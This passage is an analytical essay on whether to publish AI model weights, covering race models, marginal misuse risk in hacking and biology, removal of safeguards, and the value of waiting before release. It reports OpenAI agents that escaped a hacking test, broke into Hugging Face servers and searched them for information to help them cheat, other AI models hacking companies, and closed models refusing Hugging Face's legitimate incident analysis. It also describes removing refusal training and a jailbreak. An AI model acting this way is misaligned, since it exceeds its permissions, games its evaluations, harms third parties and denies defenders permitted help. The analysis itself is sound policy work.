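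The cybersecurity example is the weakest, because an attacker chooses the time and target while a defender has to protect everything. Suppose a city runs 200 computer systems and its AI gives each one a 99% chance of being secure. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all 200 are secure is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so an attacker with an equally good AI will usually find a way in. At 99.99% per system, the chance that all are secure rises to 98%. Zuckerberg expects AI to make most of the world's code verifiably secure one day. If it does, defenders will be safe because the flaws are gone, whether or not they have the same AI as the attackers.

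*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI releases, finds that a defender's welfare depends on its lead over the attacker and not on the level of AI they share. If both get the same model, the defender has to keep working just to maintain its position. Giving defenders the model before releasing it to the public creates a lead.

Withholding a model can also delay defenders longer than well-funded attackers, as Commey (2026) shows in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* These attackers may steal the weights, distil the model or find a foreign substitute. With Commey's illustrative numbers, they get an adequate substitute after about 13 months on average, while scattered defenders, such as maintainers of open software, need about 17. But opportunistic criminals have few substitutes and gain a lot from a release. Commey compares four release policies and finds that each is best under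 some assumptions, so the choice depends on evidence about real attackers and defenders, which the next section covers.

### How openness reduces a leader's room for caution

The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed the two effects of wider access in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" more broadly than publishing weights, to include releasing code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as developers have them. Developers who share the same methods differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them can work near the frontier. Bostrom concluded that this makes a single developer less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, as supporters of the anti-monopoly argument hope.

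The same closeness makes it harder for the leader to be careful. Suppose a developer needs six months to build and test controls after its AI is otherwise finished. It can take that time if it has a two-year lead, but in a tight race the delay would let a less careful developer overtake it. Or suppose the controls make the AI run a hundred times slower. A developer far ahead can accept this for a while, but one with close rivals probably can't.

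The more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes were probably far from the frontier, and open weights could bring some of them closer.

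Bostrom's six months happens to equal Epoch AI's stricter estimate of how far open models trail closed ones, so an open model would roughly catch up with a leader that stopped for that long. But the leader's nearest rival is usually another closed laboratory. If OpenAI were one month ahead of Anthropic and four months ahead of the best open model, it could pause for only about a month before Anthropic caught up.

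Open models limit how long the closed laboratories can slow down together before losing their lead. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). If these four made a deal that left out the open developers Moonshot and Z.ai, those developers would catch up within a few months. A regulator judging a release should therefore ask who the leader's closest rival is, and whether the laboratories ahead of the open developer are trying to coordinate.

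Bostrom also doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Openness encourages developers to share code, and systems that share code can share a flaw in their controls. Different systems can also interact in ways nobody planned, as trading programs did in the "Flash Crash" of 2010. Even a stable balance among AIs might not protect people. Bostrom compares people's possible position to that of small principalities in 17th-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with a strong state.

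Wider access to some technologies may not produce a balance of power. Bostrom imagines a case where engineering a destructive microbe becomes cheap while protection against it stays prohibitively expensive. The danger then grows with the number of people who could make one. If each of 1,000 people has a one-in-10,000 chance of releasing it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is about 10%. With 10,000 people, it is 63%.

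Openness also has safety benefits. Outside researchers may notice dangers that a developer has convinced itself aren't there. Developers also have less reason to rush if they expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race. But they have to believe that the winner will share, and Bostrom points out that a developer free to close its models at the critical moment has made no credible commitment. Meta kept Muse Spark closed after three years of Llama releases, so its rivals have reason to be sceptical.

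Publishing weights reveals less than the openness Bostrom analysed, so it should do less to narrow the leader's advantage and tighten the race.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already put the fear of a race into mathematical form. Their model has four steps:

1. Each of *n* teams has a random level of skill, *c*, between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses its safety precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
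3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, because precautions hold a team back.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means skill matters more than cutting corners.

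Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If one team reduces its precautions by a small *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing to another team is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). At that level, no team can do better by changing only its own precautions, which is called a Nash equilibrium. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

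Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here because each team is less likely to win. With five teams, each expects to win a fifth of the time, so the danger of its own AI affects its decision less than it would with two.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster in two examples:

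| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 5, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *μ* = 5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Knowing about rivals raises the risk because a leader that sees another team close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. The runner-up is usually closer with five teams than with two.

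More teams can also make the race safer, as the fall from 3% to 1% shows. When each team knows only its own skill, weak teams take risks that strong teams have little need to take, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Teams that know everyone's skill can also be safer than teams that know only their own, if enmity is low and skill matters little.

Publishing a model's weights could bring more teams into the race or make their skills more equal, both of which usually raise the risk. It also lets rivals measure exactly what the developer has achieved. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that even sharing test results could show competitors that they are behind and lead them to sacrifice safety to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports that concern, at least in a simplified race.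 But enmity between teams should fall if the losers can use the winner's model.

### Objections to the model

An open release adds fewer teams to the race than the number of downloads would suggest. Thousands of people may download K3, but very few have the chips and staff to train a better model, so most will use the technology rather than compete to build it.

A more basic objection is that teams in the model choose once and never react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Each firm can develop AI at a maximum speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

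The result depends on the "effective hazard", roughly the average danger the firms face if both race forever. Mutual restraint can last if this hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and an all-out race can last if it is at most (1 − *g*)*α*. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain restraint. Above 1, a firm would rather slow down even if its rival kept racing. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Self-interested rivals can therefore restrain each other if they both believe the danger is great enough.

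Information has the opposite effect here from its effect in the earlier model. If rivals can see each other's progress, they have less to gain by breaking an understanding to go slowly. A firm that can hide its newest models for a long time can build a large lead before its rival notices and responds. An open release shows what a developer had when it published, but not what it still keeps in-house, so laboratories that wanted to reassure one another would learn more from reports on internal models than from published weights.

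Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single winner, but several companies sell frontier models today, and the runner-up can earn billions. They treat precautions purely as a handicap, although some, such as those that stop an AI model leaking a client's files, help sell it. Both points suggest that the danger is smaller than their model predicts. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to think the danger is larger, because racing also takes time and labour away from safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation.

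A regulator with access to company records could check whether open releases make laboratories rush by comparing how long the leading ones tested their models before and after a strong open release such as K3. The anti-monopoly argument would be weaker if they cut testing short and their internal messages mentioned the release, and stronger if testing stayed the same length or grew longer. Testing times alone could mislead, because better tools can shorten a test without weakening it, and a closed rival's launch in the same month could also have made the laboratories hurry.

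### A system that improves itself

Zuckerberg admits that self-improvement is the hardest case for a balance of power. He writes that a system improving its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute.

The fraction could be very small. A laboratory with 1% of the world's compute and a 100-fold gain would have the equivalent of 100 units, against 99 for everyone else combined. OpenAI used roughly 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so it would need a gain of a little more than tenfold to exceed everyone else combined, provided nobody else made the same improvement.

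Zuckerberg suggests that several laboratories might develop self-improving AI at about the same time and check one another, but he concedes that people can't count on such systems to be benevolent. He has more confidence in his other proposal, that laboratories and cloud companies devote most of their compute to people's own goals and keep enough for self-improvement to stay competitive.

Whether dividing the compute would work depends on who gets the efficiency gains. Suppose 20 units of compute go to self-improvement and 80 to people. If the system makes only its own 20 units a hundred times as productive, it has the equivalent of 2,000 units against people's 80. If it shares the improvement, people have the equivalent of 8,000 and keep their four-to-one advantage. The laboratories would therefore have to promise both to divide the compute and to share the gains, and a company that secretly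 broke the promise could pull ahead.

An open developer slightly behind the leader could help preserve a balance of power by publishing a model with the same efficiency gain. If the efficiency came with the model, everyone could use it, and power would again depend on who had the chips. But the release might come too late. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the paper's illustrative scenario, this takes 18 months, and the second half of the progress happens in the last three months. A follower four months behind on the same path would be less than halfway through when the leader finished. If the leader's progress then levelled off, the follower would catch up within months, unless the leader had used that time to make its position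 permanent.

### Publishing a model that automates research

Suppose instead that the leader published its automated researcher. The leader's rivals could all use it, which would reduce the leader's advantage in quality. But a laboratory with 400,000 chips could run far more copies than a university, so the release wouldn't make their research equally fast. The release might speed everyone up and leave much of the leader's advantage in place.

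Gan gives a reason to expect that full openness would instead slow laboratories down. In Gan's model, a laboratory that moves faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, while all laboratories share the risk of a catastrophe. With three laboratories, each accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.083. If they chose a speed jointly, they would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.0025. Competition for the prize accounts for most of the difference, 0.075. The rest arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its speed creates.

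If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would raise the danger equally for all of them. They would then slow to the speed they would have chosen together. In Gan's scenario, this lengthens the period from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. These figures illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts. The 75% is a target taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

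Real releases fall well short of this. Laboratories release weights after a delay and keep some research private, and foreign rivals outside the arrangement can read what the others publish. Weights also leave out most of the findings that Gan's laboratories would share.

Partial openness could be worse than none if releases help a fourth laboratory reach the frontier but all four keep their newest research to themselves. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. A board deciding whether to publish a model that can do research should therefore ask whether its rivals would publish theirs too, because if they wouldn't, the release is more likely to add a competitor than to end the race.

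### Critics' replies

*The Future is for Everyone Meta* objects that Zuckerberg's remedy recreates the problem, because a handful of companies would build overwhelming compute and keep most of it. This objection is strong against Meta's plan but weaker against open weights in general, because anyone with enough chips can run a downloaded model without buying access from another company.

The post also disputes the essay's claim that if billions of people trust personal agents, developers must have solved alignment, the problem of making AI serve its users' goals. The post notes that billions of people also used Facebook, which shows only that they adopted it. An agent could be useful for years and still behave differently once it had much more power.

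Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open AI matters but says only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He wants as many competing developers as possible. More developers would reduce the chance that one flaw affects every system, but in most versions of the race model they would also raise the risk.

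Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute thinks the balance would fail because nobody could control the systems in it. He cites at least three recent incidents in which AI models, one of them Meta's, hacked other companies, and asks how anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". The incidents involved today's models, so they are only indirect evidence about superintelligence, but they show that developers already sometimes lose control of their models. If Aguirre is right, giving everyone such a system would multiply the danger, and the systems might limit one another's power without protecting people.

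Aguirre's own remedy, a government-led pause on advanced AI, also has to overcome the race. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule binding all laboratories. Open weights would complicate such a rule, because people could continue research with models they had already downloaded. Governments could still restrict the large clusters of chips needed to train successors, but a published model good at finding more efficient training methods would gradually reduce the number of chips a successor required.

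## How much misuse a release adds

Premise 5 of the argument is that a release adds less harm than it prevents. A criminal who downloads Kimi K3 could already use older open models, ordinary hacking tools and perhaps a closed model that they have learned to trick. Only the harm that the criminal could not have done without K3 counts against its release. Researchers call this added harm marginal risk. It can be close to nothing for one model and very large for a more capable one.

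### A method in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to estimate marginal risk. Several of the 25 researchers worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. The method takes one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a state agency are different threats.
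2. Describe the existing risk, meaning the harm people already do without open models.
3. List the existing defences, both technical ones, such as spam filters, and legal ones.
4. Estimate the added risk by comparing the model with closed models, web search and whatever else the same people could use.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, perhaps with the help of the same model.
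6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. An incomplete study may correctly identify a danger, but it cannot show that open weights made it worse. For example, an open model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but people can also find such information on the internet.

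The method does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to fake sexual images of real people, and found that open image generators had added considerable risk. People had adapted these generators to depict particular victims, and others with no expertise could then use the adapted versions, many of which ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. Several cases had already caused clear harm. However, a rule aimed at frontier language models would not affect these small image models.

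Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release and that it misses dangers nobody has thought of, so a board still has to make a judgment after completing all six steps.

### Testing a model without its safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can undo that training, and the developer cannot see what they do next. Only one skilled team needs to do this, because it can publish the altered copy for others to download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that developers should judge an open model by the most a capable attacker could get out of it. They also want a lower limit on dangerous capabilities for open models than for closed ones. They work at Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and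 at Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models.

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests and to score as high as possible on tests of biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They compared the altered model with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's own closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High" risk. In biology, a model is rated High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

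The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. In further biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average, and gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than a DeepSeek model that could search the web. On hacking tests, the extra training made little difference and gpt-oss never beat o3. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, mostly because they used their time badly, had trouble using their tools or stopped too soon.

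According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability in biology or hacking. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but it brought in SecureBio and published enough detail for others to criticise the test. The study could be wrong in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. But they also used small training sets and simple tools, and a determined attacker might do better.

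They also warn that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in danger even if each release adds little. Suppose each new open model is 5% more useful to criminals than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only 5%, but after twenty releases criminals have a model 2.65 times as useful as the original. A regulator can guard against this by comparing each release with a fixed starting point, such as the best open model of two years earlier, as well as with the latest rival.

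### The added risk in hacking

The six steps can be applied to a criminal hacking group that wants to find flaws in other people's software and use them to break in. Such groups have had automated tools for decades. They also have the attacker's usual advantage of needing only one flaw. Defenders use several layers of protection, rewards for people who report flaws, and the same automated tools.

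In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find software flaws automatically, and they rated the added risk as low. Open models have improved greatly since then. When the British and American governments tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it scored 32% on an exercise with 41 known flaws in Chrome, according to CAISI. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

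K3 probably added some risk of misuse by criminal groups, even though closed models that scored more than twice as high already existed. The testers switched off those models' safeguards, but the public versions have them, as TechInformed points out. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal group choosing a model in July could therefore use K3 freely, use the weaker GLM-5.2, or try to get a stronger closed model to do work it was designed to refuse.

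How much risk a release adds depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. If criminals can easily trick Claude into helping, K3 gives them little new help. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe. A regulator could check whether they are by hiring testers to attack the public versions.

K3's size also limits who can misuse it, since running one copy takes at least 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. This hardware requirement offers some protection against teenagers, much less against organised criminals who can rent the chips, and none against a hostile state.

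It is hard to tell how often attackers use open models. The most prominent AI attack of 2026 involved closed ones. In July, a swarm of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and took thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know whether the attackers had used a closed or an open model. OpenAI later said the agents were its own models, which had got onto the internet during a test of their hacking skills and searched Hugging Face's servers for information that would help them cheat. According to Fortune (2026), they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released.

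OpenAI's security staff had noticed the unusual activity themselves. If criminals had run K3 on their own machines, no developer would have seen the activity, and Hugging Face might never have learned which model they used. A short list of known attacks with open models is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Investigators can look for indirect signs, such as altered models on public sites and the kinds of abuse that developers of closed models see on their services, but Tse and colleagues accept that these signs leave much of the misuse hidden.

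### The added risk in biology

Among biological threats, OpenAI and others worry most about a person with little training using AI to create a dangerous virus. Much of the necessary information is already public, and Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding it. They also suggest that information may not be the main obstacle. Someone who knows what to do still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Existing defences include limits on dangerous materials and checks by companies that make DNA to order.

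Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps with practical skill in a trial of 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. The participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory on five tasks that together resembled the work of reverse genetics, in which scientists change genes to learn what they do. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody helped either group in person.

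The trial found no significant difference between the groups on its main measure. This is the best evidence so far that AI that does well on written biology tests may not make a novice competent in the laboratory. The models were closed, but their developers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so participants had much the same freedom as someone with a downloaded open-weight model.

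However, the result is out of date because the trial used mid-2025 models, which open models such as GLM-5.2 have since overtaken. Nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models.

A trial of this size can also miss a real effect. Suppose AI doubled a novice's chance of finishing a difficult project from 5% to 10%. With about 76 people in each group, about four would finish without AI and eight with it, on average, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might need help only with planning or an unfamiliar technique.

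Biological misuse is harder to judge than hacking because the worst outcome is rare and very large. Suppose a release adds one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. That is an average of 100 extra deaths a year, which a legislator would take seriously. But the release would have a 99.9% chance of causing no such attack in ten years, so a decade without one would reveal almost nothing about the risk.

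Mark Zuckerberg, writing for Meta in August 2026, takes some comfort in the fact that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He proposes that developers and governments adjust their approach if harmful cases begin to appear. This would be sensible for a closed model, which the developer can change or withdraw, but a developer cannot withdraw an open model once harmful cases appear.

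### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A safeguard would be more useful for open weights if people could not remove it afterwards. One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some, they first removed documents containing terms linked to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents.

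The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology but as well as the other models on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models remained resistant to this training, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred rounds of further training. When a second AI model reviewed the flagged documents, filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

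Filtering has a serious gap, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that other safeguards helped with this, but no combination they tried withstood every attack. K3 is also about 400 times as large as their models, and a larger model might work out more of what the filter removed.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is less encouraging. The company cut some of the biology material in the model's training data by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. Halving the material may not be enough, since a model trained on half as much text about viruses still learns a good deal about them.

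Filtering will probably work less well for hacking. A developer can remove texts on dangerous biological viruses without making the model worse at law or accounting, but finding flaws in software takes the same skills as repairing them. Some researchers are therefore trying to train models whose dangerous skills sit in a separate part, which the developer could leave out of the release. Tse and colleagues report that this has worked only in small models so far. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic, calls the approach promising, and his company is among those working on it.

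Developers can also supply filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who runs the model can switch these off, but they help honest users avoid accidents and may deter people with little skill. A board should not count them as protection against a serious attacker.

### Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders

A model that helps attackers might help defenders even more. Supporters of the July 2026 letter published by Microsoft argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' to detect and respond to attacks. Zuckerberg agrees and writes that open-source software has proven more secure because more people can find and fix its flaws.

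Open-source software is only loosely comparable to open model weights. Public code helps more people find and repair flaws in the program itself, but a model with public weights can be used by more people to find flaws in everyone else's programs, and only some of them will want to repair what they find. Hospitals and small towns are often slow to install even free repairs.

Zuckerberg's best example is Hugging Face, which he says relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities" after a security incident. The company's own account supports part of this. Its staff first sent records of the July attack to closed models, but safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work. Hugging Face then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 events. This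 let the company reconstruct the attack and identify the stolen passwords and keys in hours instead of days, without sensitive data leaving the company.

Hugging Face repaired the flaws that had let the attackers in, but it doesn't say that GLM-5.2 helped with the repairs. The open model helped the company investigate the attack when closed models would not. That is still good evidence for open weights, whether or not GLM-5.2 is the best model in the world.

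Closed developers could solve part of this problem by giving known security teams versions with fewer restrictions. The teams would still have to send their records to another company and get approval before an attack began. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models.

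Attackers can use the same freedom that helped Hugging Face. A model that can't tell an investigator from an attacker has to help both or refuse both, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop tools for breaking into software.

Amodei doubts that wide access generally favours defenders and thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers. He worries most about biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a weapon that causes a pandemic, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Giving every laboratory the same model would speed up vaccine research, but clinical trials, manufacturing and delivery would still take time.

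In response, Zuckerberg proposes controlling physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and approving new medicines faster. Both would help whether or not developers publish weights. They address Amodei's concern only if governments put them in place before dangerous models become available, and if the materials are rare enough to control.

A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers within days, so a better model can help defenders almost as quickly as attackers. Nobody can update people's immune systems that way, so a legislator could reasonably accept Zuckerberg's argument for most hacking tools and Amodei's for biology.

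Amodei would settle such questions with the mandatory safety tests he proposes. Tests can show what a model is able to do, but they are much worse at showing whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from it. That also depends on things like how quickly hospitals install security patches and how many vaccine factories a country has, so anyone relying on such tests would need to study the defenders too.

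### What publishing GPT-6 Astra would add

In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, one level above High. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Thirteen months earlier, OpenAI had released the weights of gpt-oss because it found that the model added little to what criminals already had. The same reasoning counts strongly against releasing Astra's weights, because criminals have nothing like the full version.

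If open models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, as AISI estimated, someone could publish a model with Astra's September abilities between January and April 2027. Publishing Astra at once would give attackers those abilities several months earlier. It would also give other developers a better model to build on, so the next dangerous open model might arrive sooner.

The value of those months depends on what defenders do with them. Suppose Astra can find a serious flaw in each of 1,000 hospital networks, and a comparable open model will appear in five months whatever OpenAI does. While access is restricted, selected defenders repair 20% of the remaining networks each month. Once anyone can download such a model, more people help and the rate doubles to 40%. The table shows the number of unrepaired networks attackers could break into each month, summed over all months until the repairs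 are finished.

| OpenAI's choice and the attackers' position | Total exposure, in network-months |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 2,500 |
| Restrict for five months; attackers have nothing comparable | 819 |
| The same, but selected defenders repair only 2% a month | 2,260 |
| Restrict for five months; attackers already have a comparable model | 4,181 |

Restricting access cuts the exposure by two-thirds if attackers have no substitute and the selected defenders work quickly. If the defenders work slowly, most of the benefit disappears. If attackers have stolen Astra or secretly built something similar, restricting access does more harm than publishing Astra, because it mainly holds back the defenders.

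The numbers are invented, but a regulator could collect real ones by asking OpenAI how many organisations have the full version, how many serious flaws they have found, and how many of those flaws the owners of the affected systems have fixed. Evidence of theft, or of attacks that only a model like Astra could carry out, would strengthen the case for publishing.

Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, it first let selected security partners test the model, then offered it as a service, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. It announced this plan on 14 August and released the weights on 4 September, so anyone who got access in between had at most three weeks' head start. That may be long enough to repair a popular browser but is unlikely to be long enough to repair the networks of a thousand hospitals.

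Krikorian objects that a closed developer can cut off only its own customers, and that two million open models are already on Hugging Face. He is right that restricting Astra does nothing about those models. But none of them is known to match the full version of Astra, so their availability doesn't show that publishing it would be harmless.

Publishing Astra will add less risk as open models catch up, and little once one of them matches it. This creates a problem for the marginal-risk method. Suppose Moonshot and Z.ai both reach Astra's level in February. Each can argue that its release adds almost nothing because the other is about to publish anyway. Both then publish, although criminals would have had neither model if both had waited. A regulator should ask both what one release adds when the others go ahead and what would happen if every developer at the same level held back.

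## Deciding on a release that cannot be recalled

A developer that publishes weights cannot take them back if it has misjudged the marginal risk. If it waits, it can still publish later, so waiting has option value, which is the benefit of learning more before taking a step that cannot be undone. That value depends on how much the developer learns and what other developers and governments do while it waits.

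### Why published weights stay published

Once someone has downloaded a model, their copy works without any contact with the developer. The developer can delete its own files and ask Hugging Face to do the same, but anyone with a copy can put it back online. The developer can also publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch, and people who prefer the old version because of its flaws will keep it.

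Anthropic had more control over Claude Fable 5 because it had kept the weights. After the US government objected to a jailbreak in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew the model, trained a new filter and restored access 19 days later. The company said the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. If the weights had been public, the filter would have stopped only people who chose to install it. The recall may have achieved little, though, because Anthropic found that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws.

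A closed model's weights can also leak. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

Whoever can recall a model can also cut off its users, as happened to Fable 5's foreign customers. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* accepts that nobody can recall released weights or add safeguards to them later. It still supports open weights because they end a dependence that "lets one government switch off national capability overnight".

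In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some models might soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers should assess the risks before a release they cannot reverse. They also thought developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages or giving researchers special access.

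### What waiting is worth

An example shows when a developer should wait. Suppose publishing a model brings 6 units of benefit in each of two periods, after which newer models replace it. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it causes 100 units of harm. Never publishing it is worth 0.

If the developer publishes now, it can expect 6 + 6 − 10% × 100 = 2. If it waits one period for a perfect test, it loses the first 6 but publishes only if the model is safe, so it can expect 90% × 6 = 5.4. Waiting is better, even though it gives up half the benefits.

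If the test misses half of all dangerous models, the developer will publish in 95% of cases, including 5% in which the model is dangerous. Waiting is then worth 95% × 6 − 5% × 100 = 0.7, which is less than publishing now. If the test misses a share *m* of dangerous models, waiting is worth 5.4 − 9.4*m*, which beats publishing now only if *m* is below about 36%.

The danger must also have a probability of at least about 6.4% to justify waiting a period, even for a perfect test. A board could therefore reasonably publish a small model at once and hold back a much more capable one.

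Waiting loses much of the benefit in this example because the test takes up half the model's useful life, so a shorter test would lose much less. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. If a model is useful for six months, a 90-day test takes up half that time, while a 30-day test leaves 10 of the 12 units of benefit.

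| Choice | 90-day test | 30-day test |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a perfect test | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| Wait for a test that misses half of dangerous models | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| Publish now, without a test | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A 30-day test is worth the delay if it catches at least 23% of dangerous models. People lose less from the delay if the developer offers the model as a service during the test, when it can still be withdrawn.

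There is little public evidence of how many dangerous models would be missed by the US government's testing centre, CAISI, which has since been renamed. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A regulator could measure a centre's miss rate by secretly including models with known dangerous abilities among those it tests. This could still underestimate the miss rate, because testers are more likely to find the kinds of danger that someone has already thought of.

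### If dominance is permanent too

Supporters of open weights can reply that waiting may also do permanent harm. While a developer tests its model, a rival laboratory or a government might gain power that nobody can later take away.

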